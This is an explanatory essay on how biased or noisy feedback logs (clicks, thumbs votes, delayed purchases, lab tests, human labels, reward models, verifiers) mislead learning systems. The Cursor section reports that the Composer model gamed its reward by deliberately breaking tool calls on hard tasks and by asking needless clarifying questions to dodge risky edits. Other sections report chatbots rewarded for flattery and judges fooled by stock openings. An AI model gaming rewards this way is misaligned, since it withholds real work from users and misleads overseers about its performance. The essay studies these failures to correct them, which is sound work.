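Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and reran the comparison. Position bias was clearly present, and four ways of estimating it roughly agreed. Correcting for it reliably improved predictions of clicks, but brought small gains at best, and sometimes losses, when rankings were judged against experts' ratings. For language models trained from scratch on the clicks, correcting with inverse-propensity weighting lowered the ranking score from 7.25 to 6.30 with one training loss and from 8.48 to 7.45 with another. A different correction raised the score with the first loss from 7.25 to 7.46. BM25, an old formula that matches words in the query to words in the document, scored higher than every model they trained on clicks.

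Hager and colleagues consider several explanations, including that users and experts want different things. Weighting clicks by 1/p corrects for where people looked but not for why they clicked, so a perfectly corrected click rate can still disagree with an expert's rating, and it isn't obvious that the expert is right. They also note that the experts rated many weak results that never appeared in the click data, and that Baidu's existing ranker was strong.

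Another possible explanation is that the model of the user is too simple. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked at the Baidu sessions that had clicks. About two-thirds had one click, a third had two, and 1.2% had more. Someone who finds a good answer stops clicking, so other good results go unclicked even though the user saw them. A method that treated unclicked results near the top as probably irrelevant did worst. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second propensity, the probability that the whole list attracts a click.

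| Method | Ranking score on Baidu's expert ratings (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| BM25, no click data | 0.4769 |
| Clicks, no correction | 0.4948 |
| Clicks weighted by position | 0.4925 |
| Clicks weighted by position and by list | 0.5020 |

Weighting by position alone again did not help, but the richer model improved results by about 1.5% over no correction. BM25 did worse here than training on uncorrected clicks, unlike in Hager and colleagues' tests, so the choice of inputs and training sessions matters at least as much as the correction.

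A more basic problem is that a strong existing ranker can make it impossible to separate the effect of a result's position on clicks from the effect of its relevance. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyzes this problem for a type of model common in industry, which adds a position score to a relevance score and converts the sum into a click probability. Suppose a result always appears third and its sum is −2. The position could contribute −1 and the relevance −1, or the position −2 and the relevance 0. Both versions predict the same clicks, so collecting more of the same logs can't show which is correct. Showing the result in different positions solves the problem, as does having similar results in different positions, provided the model judges relevance from their features.

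The model's errors can still correlate with the old ranker's choices. If that ranker promotes certain results for business reasons the new model can't see, the new model will wrongly attribute their extra clicks to position or relevance. In simulations, this distortion grew as the old ranker's choices became less random. The paper recommends that engineers randomise some rankings where practical and check whether click-prediction errors correlate with placement.

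### Votes from volunteers

Users decide whether to leave a record when feedback is collected through thumbs and hearts. In a hypothetical example, two chatbot answers each have 10,000 readers. Answer A is better, but readers who like B are more inclined to say so than readers who like A.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them who vote | 1% | 5% |
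| Thumbs up | 70 | 200 |
| Dissatisfied readers | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of them who vote | 2% | 2% |
| Thumbs down | 60 | 120 |
| Thumbs up as a share of votes | 54% | 63% |

The worse answer gets the better score. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

odds of a thumbs-up among votes = true odds of satisfaction × (voting rate of the satisfied / voting rate of the dissatisfied)

For A this is 7/3 × 1/2, or about 1.2. For B it is 4/6 × 5/2, or about 1.7. A policy can therefore raise its score either by satisfying more people or by getting more of the satisfied ones to vote, and the log doesn't show which of these happened.

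In principle, inverse-propensity weighting would fix this too. Dividing 70 by 0.01 and 200 by 0.05 gives back 7,000 and 4,000. But nobody knows the 1% and 5% response rates, because working them out requires the opinions of people who didn't respond. A search engine can estimate its propensities by moving results and observing the effect, but a company has no equivalent experiment for silent readers. If it sends out a survey, it again gets answers only from those who reply.

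*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining chatbots in live use, reports that users often left no thumbs vote when the chatbot asked a sensible clarifying question early on, then gave one for the concrete answer at the end. A model trained to predict these votes therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to vote as a conversation closed, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so their votes rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative votes also differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the reply. The team chose not to train directly on these signals, but kept them as one of several scores for choosing among candidate replies.

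Bad experiences can also go unrecorded. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave people scenarios in which a chatbot had gone wrong. Participants readily chose the thumbs-up/thumbs-down buttons to give feedback on an unhelpful answer. When an answer seemed potentially harmful, some instead searched the menus for a way to report it or wanted to tell the chatbot itself, especially if they saw the buttons as a simple vote. The study was small and the situations were hypothetical, but if the finding holds in real use, a log of thumbs ratings under-counts the failures a company would most want to know about.

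The size of the distortion is hard to determine. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% in live chatbots, with some groups of requests 10 to 30 times more likely to receive feedback than others. In its simulation, 62.5% of answers are good, and dissatisfied users can also be up to ten times more likely to respond than satisfied ones. If that tenfold ratio applied to all requests, an estimate based on the votes would be about 14%.

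One remedy is to estimate quality separately for each topic and weight the topics by their share of all traffic. This keeps topics whose users vote often from counting too much. On its own, it doesn't correct for differences between users who vote and users who don't within a topic. The overall estimate is also only as good as the estimate for the topic with the least vote coverage.

### Purchases that haven't happened yet

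The problem is milder in advertising, because the missing outcomes are often recorded later. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a public data set from the advertising company Criteo, about 58.7% of eventual purchases happen within a day of the click. The rest happen over a month. If 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, counting "no purchase yet" as "no purchase" after one day gives a purchase rate of about 5.9%.

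A log that misses late purchases can rank adverts in the wrong order, because it misses a larger share of purchases for products that people take longer to buy. Suppose 4% of people who tap an advert for a phone case buy it, 90% of them within a day. For a sofa, 6% of those who tap the advert buy it, but only 40% of them within a day. After one day, the log shows purchase rates of 3.6% for the phone case and 2.4% for the sofa. A policy trained on this log will favour products that people buy quickly.

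Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) added a second model alongside the one for purchases, which predicts how long buyers take. If someone hasn't bought after t days, the chance that they still will is

p × e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p × e^(−λt))

Here p is the chance of ever buying and λ sets how quickly buyers act. For the sofa, p is 0.06, and if 40% of the remaining buyers buy each day, e^(−λt) is 0.6^t. After one day without a purchase, the chance of a sale is still 3.7%, more than half the original 6%. After ten days it is 0.04%, and the click can safely count as a "no". Training therefore gives a recent click without a purchase much less weight as evidence than an old one.

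The formula assumes an exponential delay, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining buyers buys each day. Overall, Criteo's figures have a longer tail than that. If 58.7% of buyers bought on day one and the same fraction of the rest bought on each later day, nearly 99% would have bought by day five. A mixture of fast and slow advertisers could explain some of the long tail. However, *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, often follow no standard family of curves, and can change over time.

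Later methods relied less on that assumption. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, reweighted the training examples to correct for the difference between early and final labels, and did better than the existing method in offline and live tests. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a scheme by Ktena and colleagues for systems that train continuously. The pipeline immediately logs every click as a negative example. If a purchase follows, it adds a copy of the click as a positive example and leaves the original in place. With 1,000 clicks and 100 purchases, the stream contains 1,000 negatives and 100 positives. The share of positives is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, which understates the purchase rate, but the ratio of positives to negatives is 100/1,000, or 10%, which is the true rate. The system can therefore train on the faulty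 labels immediately and correct the prediction afterwards.

These corrections have a large advantage over any available for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because after a month the engineers can look up who bought and see how far off the early estimates were.

### Tests ordered for a reason

Hospital records contain a blood test result only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors order tests because something worries them. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information the act of ordering a test provides by itself. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to test how well 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. For each kind, they compared the test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week, and the gap since the last test of the same kind).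 The result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 kinds of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those.

The timing of a white blood cell test is related to how sick the patient is. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues point out that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival was also lower when tests were close together. It was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but above 95% for those with an abnormal count after at least a year without a test. Doctors who retest a patient within hours have usually seen something that worries them.

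Some of the 4 am effect comes from patients being in hospital overnight. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, notes that staff routinely draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. Adjusting for whether the patient was in hospital explained only part of the pattern in Boston. Blood chemistry also varies naturally through the day. The models were deliberately simple, and each used only one kind of test and no diagnoses or drugs, so a fuller model would probably gain less from knowing the time of a test. The records date from 2001 to 2006. Even with these caveats, a record is not a neutral list of body measurements.

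Patients without tests also differ from patients with them. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones. Engineers who train a treatment policy only on patients with plenty of data therefore select sicker patients. The circadian review describes a related mistake, in which researchers attributed a 24-hour rhythm in intensive care patients' glucose levels to the body clock. Part of the rhythm came from staff testing sicker patients more often.

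Filling in missing values with estimates doesn't remove the information in which tests doctors chose to order. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills in missing laboratory values before making its prediction, and acknowledges that the model can still partly detect the pattern of testing. This may help when predicting who is ill. It is riskier when a policy acts on that pattern, because the pattern partly reflects how worried the doctors were. If doctors start to rely on the policy and order fewer tests on their own judgement, the data will no longer show their worry, even though the patients are as ill as before.

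Joachims and colleagues state that their inverse-propensity weighting method requires propensities to depend only on information the system has. That condition can fail here. For example, a doctor may order a test because the patient looks grey, and the patient's appearance may never be recorded.

### Cursor's coding model

In these examples, the gaps in the log come from users, shoppers and doctors. A policy can also learn to create gaps itself, as Cursor found with its coding model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company usually trains such models on simulated coding tasks. Cursor began to train on live use as well because a developer is much harder to simulate than a developer's computer.

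In each cycle, customers use the current version of Composer. Software in the editor turns their reactions into signals, and Cursor's pipeline reduces billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to rewards. Engineers compute an update to all the model's weights, test the new version for anything that has got worse, and release it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day. The speed matters because the reward is noisy, and training is more reliable when the data come from the same version of the model that the update will change.

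For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report a live comparison between versions. The share of edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also miss some failures. A developer who gives up and writes the code by hand sends no dissatisfied message, and an edit with a subtle bug stays in the code until somebody notices the bug.

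Cursor's Composer model often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

Composer can raise its average reward by breaking the tool call on hard requests, because the pipeline then discards them. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and 100 requests include 60 easy ones, with a 90% success rate, and 40 hard ones, with a 20% success rate. If Composer tries everything, it succeeds 62 times and fails 38 times, for an average reward of 0.24. If it breaks the tool call on every hard request, only the 60 easy ones are counted, with 54 successes and 6 failures, for an average of 0.80. The measured reward more than triples, even though customers get eight fewer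 working solutions.

Training can encourage outputs that get discarded, even though they earn no reward. This is probably because the probabilities of a model's possible outputs must add up to 1. Each failed attempt at a hard task makes honest attempts less likely, so outputs that training never penalises become more likely.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the invented case, breaking the call on all 40 hard requests would give 54 successes and 46 failures, an average of 0.08, so trying them is again the better choice.

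The other exploit was harder to spot because the behaviour is sometimes right. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. With the same +1 and −1, a question scores 0, which is better than the expected reward for any edit with less than an even chance of success. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise unnecessary ones, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. Engineers saw the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the new formula. For a similar choice in Copilot, GitHub's team filled this gap by having a judge score the decision to make no edit.

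At Cursor, failed edits were not recorded, and the model asked too many clarifying questions. But in *CharacterFlywheel*, users rarely gave clarifying questions a thumbs-up, so a model trained on their votes would ask too few.

### Do real users make exploits harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step between a customer's reaction and the reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish. If the reward truly captures what users want, the researchers say, raising it by definition improves the model, and every attempted exploit reveals a flaw in the system.

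That "if" makes the conclusion close to a tautology, and the condition failed in both of Cursor's own examples. A user whose request ended in a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but the pipeline discarded the example, so the annoyance never reached the training data. In the clarifying-questions example, engineers caught the problem by watching a chart. Unforgiving users help only if their displeasure reaches either the training data or a person who can act on it.

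Some evidence supports the broader idea that users supply information other sources lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised faulty answers with or without seeing the user's feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem more often, yet in most settings a language model acting as judge preferred the ones made without it. Kuaishou's engineers claim in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, much as Cursor does, that training on real user feedback carries less risk of exploits than training on a learned reward model. The slight edge they found in watch time is weak support, because an exploit that kept people watching would also raise watch time.

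The argument is weakest when people like the exploit. Warm goodbyes attract hearts, and Han and colleagues found that the version of Meta's chatbot that earned 28% more hearts also began to end conversations needlessly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could disempower the user, for example by distorting their picture of reality. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. Some had apparently adopted false beliefs because of what the model told them, and such users have no reason to complain.

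Cursor's argument is probably stronger for coding than for conversation, because a developer can run the program and see it crash. That protects against failures that show up quickly, but a security hole may take months to surface. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and by the time the hole is found, the company has trained and replaced hundreds of versions. Cursor expects its models to work on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues predict that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, since users will be judging finished work.

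## What errors enter the values that are recorded?

A complete log can still contain wrong values. A test suite can pass a broken program, and an oxygen monitor can show a safe reading for a patient whose oxygen is dangerously low. How much these errors harm a learning system often depends less on their frequency than on whether they favour some actions or people over others.

### When noise is harmless

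Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let p be the true success rate. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the instrument records as successes, and b the false-negative rate, the share of successes that it records as failures. Successes add p(1 − b) to the average reward and failures add (1 − p)a, so

expected measured reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

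Suppose one coding policy solves 60% of its tasks and another solves 50%. If the tests pass 10% of incorrect solutions (a = 0.1) and fail 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), the first policy scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 52% and the second scores 45%. Both scores are too low, but the better policy still ranks first. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, so it takes about twice as many tasks to tell the two apart.

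This works as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, every policy gets the same score, and if it is above 1, the worst policy gets the highest score.

The two policies must also share the same error rates. Suppose the weaker one tends to write programs that fail only on unusual inputs, which the tests don't cover, so its false-positive rate is 0.35. Its score becomes 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 57.5%, which is higher than the better policy's score. Training on this reward would favour programs with faults that the tests miss.

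When a reward can take more than two values, recording errors can change which policy looks best even if the error rates are the same for every policy, as *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out. Suppose a reply can earn 0, 0.5 or 1, and the instrument records 30% of the 1s as 0s but makes no other mistakes. A policy that earns 1 on 60% of its replies and 0 on the rest drops from an average of 0.6 to 0.42, which puts it below a policy that always earns 0.5 and is recorded correctly.

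### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

true success rate = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the better coding policy, this gives (0.52 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 60%, which is its true success rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applies the same correction to each reward as it arrives. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and a recorded 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7, or about −0.14. A true success then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a true failure earns 0.

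If a and b are the same for every policy, the correction cannot change how policies rank, because it only shifts and rescales their scores. The correction matters when a policy can influence how many rewards it collects, as with longer video sessions. Without it, a policy that fails at every step still earns 0.1 per step. Wang and colleagues report that, on five Atari games, their method improved a standard algorithm's average score by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at a 30% error rate.

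The correction assumes that engineers know a and b, that these rates depend only on whether the outcome was truly a success, and that they don't add up to 1. Applying a = 0.1 to the weaker coding policy, whose real false-positive rate is 0.35, gives (0.575 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 68%. This is further from the policy's true rate of 50% than the raw 57.5%.

Corrected rewards also vary more. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows by at most a factor on the order of 1 / (1 − a − b)². The factor is about 2 in the coding example, but 100 if a and b add up to 0.9.

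When the error rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated readings. If the same action in the same situation always has the same true reward, they can combine its readings into a best estimate of that reward, then count how often single readings differ from the estimate. This method can't detect an error that the instrument makes every time, because the estimate will contain the same error.

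### Health costs as a measure of need

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores from one widely used product, along with the patients' later costs and health. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the data covered about 100,000 risk scores, and the programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th for further consideration.

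At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those getting extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%.

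The software predicted costs, and the health system treated costs as a measure of need. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one can get only $7,000 because of poor access. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank that patient as less in need. Checking its predictions against actual costs would not reveal this error, which is why cost looked like a good proxy by some measures of accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of illness, such as uncontrolled disease.

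Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* adds that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The original analysis assumed that enrolment in the programme did not affect later costs or health. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed the data and found that cost makes different errors for patients inside and outside it:

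| Patients | High cost without high need (a) | High need without high cost (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Guerdan and colleagues think enrolled patients cost more probably because they get closer medical supervision. But the software picks patients with high predicted costs, so some of the difference would probably appear even if the programme had no effect.

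If supervision does explain the difference, a policy trained to keep costs down would learn to exclude people from a programme that reduces need. For example, if half of a group has a high need and the programme reduces this to 30%, then by the formula the share with high costs rises from 0.37 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 49% to 0.64 + 0.23 × 0.3 = 71%.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore use separate values of a and b for each action. They estimate a as the rate of high costs among a type of patient who never has a high need, and 1 − b as the rate among a type who always does. This requires both types to exist, and error rates that don't vary between patients given the same treatment. They also reweight the data to correct for who received which treatment. In tests built on randomised trials in health care and employment, models that corrected only for measurement error or only for the effects of treatment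 were considerably less reliable than this method.

### Oxygen readings and family history

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through a fingertip and measuring how much of it is absorbed. Hospitals can check the estimate against a direct measurement of blood from an artery. Records from the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020 include pairs of these measurements taken at most ten minutes apart. When the oximeter read 92 to 96%, the direct measurement was below 88% in 88 of 749 pairs for Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 pairs for White patients (3.6%). In data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients.

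NEJM Journal Watch describes a later study of more than 128,000 pairs of readings from over 26,000 patients at three academic medical centres. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were again significantly more likely to have low oxygen that the pulse oximeter missed. These studies use self-reported race as a stand-in for skin colour. They also include only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial blood test, so the exact rates may not apply to healthier patients.

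A policy that gives extra oxygen only when the oximeter reads below 92% would give none at readings of 92 to 96%. In Michigan, the direct measurement was below 88% for about 117 of every 1,000 such readings in Black patients, against 36 of every 1,000 in White patients. If the policy's reward also comes from the oximeter, all of these cases count as successes. As with the draughty thermostat, nothing inside the loop shows the error. Adjusting every reading by the same amount would not fix this, because the device's errors differ between patients. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed, in draft guidance, that manufacturers test oximeters on more people, with a wider range of skin tones.

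Questionnaires can cause the same problem. Risk scores for disease often use family history, which is under-reported more in Black patients' records. A model that isn't given a patient's race has to treat "no family history" as equally informative for everyone. According to *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, such a model underpredicted risk for Black participants. When the model also used race, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. Other differences between the groups could contribute to this, although the result persisted when the researchers added controls for them.

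Race adjustments are controversial because they can move Black patients into lower risk categories and make them lose access to screening. Whether an adjustment helps depends on which way the original measurement was wrong.

### Errors in human labels

When a reward comes from people's judgements, the people are the instrument. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychology and survey research to describe their mistakes:

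label = true value + item difficulty + rater's bias + situational noise

Item difficulty is error that comes from the item being labelled. For example, readers of the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" might wonder whether the bird or the cage can talk. A rater's bias is stable, so someone with no medical training may mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time. Situational noise changes from one session to the next, for instance when a tired rater gets an easy question about Venus wrong.

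These errors need different remedies. Suppose an ambiguous chatbot reply leads everyone to score it 10 points too high on average. Raters typically differ from one another by 6 points, and each rater's own scores vary by 8. The spread of a single score around the group's average is then √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. Averaging one score from each of 25 raters reduces that spread to 2 points. Averaging 25 scores from one rater reduces it only to about 6, because that person's bias remains. Neither method reduces the shared error of 10 points. To remove it, the company would have to rewrite the question or the instructions.

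Chew and colleagues tested the model on data in which several people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and found evidence of all three kinds of error. They also allow for tasks without a single right answer, such as deciding whether a remark is hateful. If two raters sincerely disagree, correcting for each rater's supposed bias would erase the opinions the company was paying for.

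### What reward models prefer

Reward models can learn any feature that correlates with good ratings. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this, including the one that led a major public ranking.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school maths problems, where extra words don't make an answer more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the short or the wordy version.

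None of the five models reliably recognised correct answers regardless of length. An older model, based on DeBERTa, often chose the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models made the opposite mistake and penalised wordy correct answers. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for long replies, and had apparently overcorrected.

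The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained this hedge. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, although a user would want a wrong answer to express doubt. Training a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

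Fein and colleagues found that a bias toward agreeing with the user also persists, and that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. They could reduce simpler biases, such as those for length and confidence, without retraining. For length, they took the difference between the reward model's average internal activity on long answers and on short ones, and subtracted the component along this "length direction" before computing the score. The method worked poorly for agreement and style, and removing one bias can push a reward model toward another.

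### Goblins at OpenAI

A chatbot's habit is usually hard to trace to a fault in its reward, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the company did so. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics and found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

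At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the personality. To test the reward, staff compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to outputs with these words.

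The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI's plausible explanation is that the reward made the words more frequent in the model's outputs during training, and some of those outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen texts. These examples reinforced the habit without the reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

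OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered that personality, so engineers added an instruction against them to Codex, the company's coding tool. The increase fits OpenAI's explanation, but the company describes no experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward or without the recycled examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

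Mentioning goblins in metaphors does little harm, and people noticed it partly because it was odd. If a reward slightly favoured confident answers, those answers could spread in the same way, and few users would find anything strange to report.

### Verifiers that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

Verifiers make errors, as human raters and reward models do, even though they check an answer against something definite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects measured error rates for verifiers. The table below shows some of these rates and adds the score that each verifier would give to a model that is right 60% of the time. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition maths problems.

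| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted (a) | Right answers rejected (b) | 1 − a − b | Score for a model that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 54% |
| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 64% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on other test sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 37% |

Rules that compare an answer with a stored one err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these were rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. Across four configurations of widely used maths checkers, the acceptance rate for the same set of rewritten answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, although every answer was mathematically identical to the stored one. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was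 10,000 or more.

Software tests more often err by accepting wrong code than by rejecting correct code, since they try only some of the possible inputs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks. But when a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it, rather than on its general type.

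Language models that act as judges can approve a response that consists only of a colon. Single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought process:" led one large Llama model to accept wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average, and even OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Polling several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

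### Do verifier errors ruin training?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much such errors matter. One side holds that they mostly slow a model down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training that, like Cursor's, compares a language model's attempts at the same task with each other. If w is the share of wrong answers, their simplified model gives

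rate of change of w = −η × (1 − a − b) / σ × w²(1 − w)²

Here η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the measured rewards. Everything except 1 − a − b is positive, so the sign of that term determines the direction of change. If a + b is below 1, wrong answers disappear. At exactly 1 nothing changes on average, and above 1 wrong answers replace the correct ones. Experiments with a small Qwen model that wrote Python programs showed the same boundary.

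In this model noise affects only the speed of learning, but the delay can be very long. Late in training, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t (where t is training time) if there are any false negatives, and to 1/t² if there are none. Reducing the remaining errors tenfold therefore takes ten times as much training in the first case, but only about three times as much in the second. If the amount of training is fixed, slower learning may well mean worse results. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments of this kind in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

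Some models tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on basic Python problems and sometimes flipped the results for a whole group of attempts at once. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the test set had only 90 problems and the margin of error at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

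Flipping a whole group turns every better-than-average attempt into a worse-than-average one and vice versa, so the update points in exactly the wrong direction. If this happens with probability q, the average update is (1 − 2q) times the clean one. At 20%, it is 60% as large and still points the right way, which is why flipping whole groups does so little harm. Flipping individual attempts did more damage in the same setup: at a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups.

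Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, whereas a real verifier often repeats the same mistake. They also replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass. In single runs, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge the evidence that models can learn from bad labels. A 2025 experiment had found that a Qwen maths model improved almost as much when trained with "incorrect" stored answers as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the "incorrect" answers and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

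After Zhu and Kang removed the right answers, the trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Correcting the updates for noise didn't help, even when they supplied the true error rates. They also corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave results 5.7 to 12.1 points worse than training on the corrected ones.

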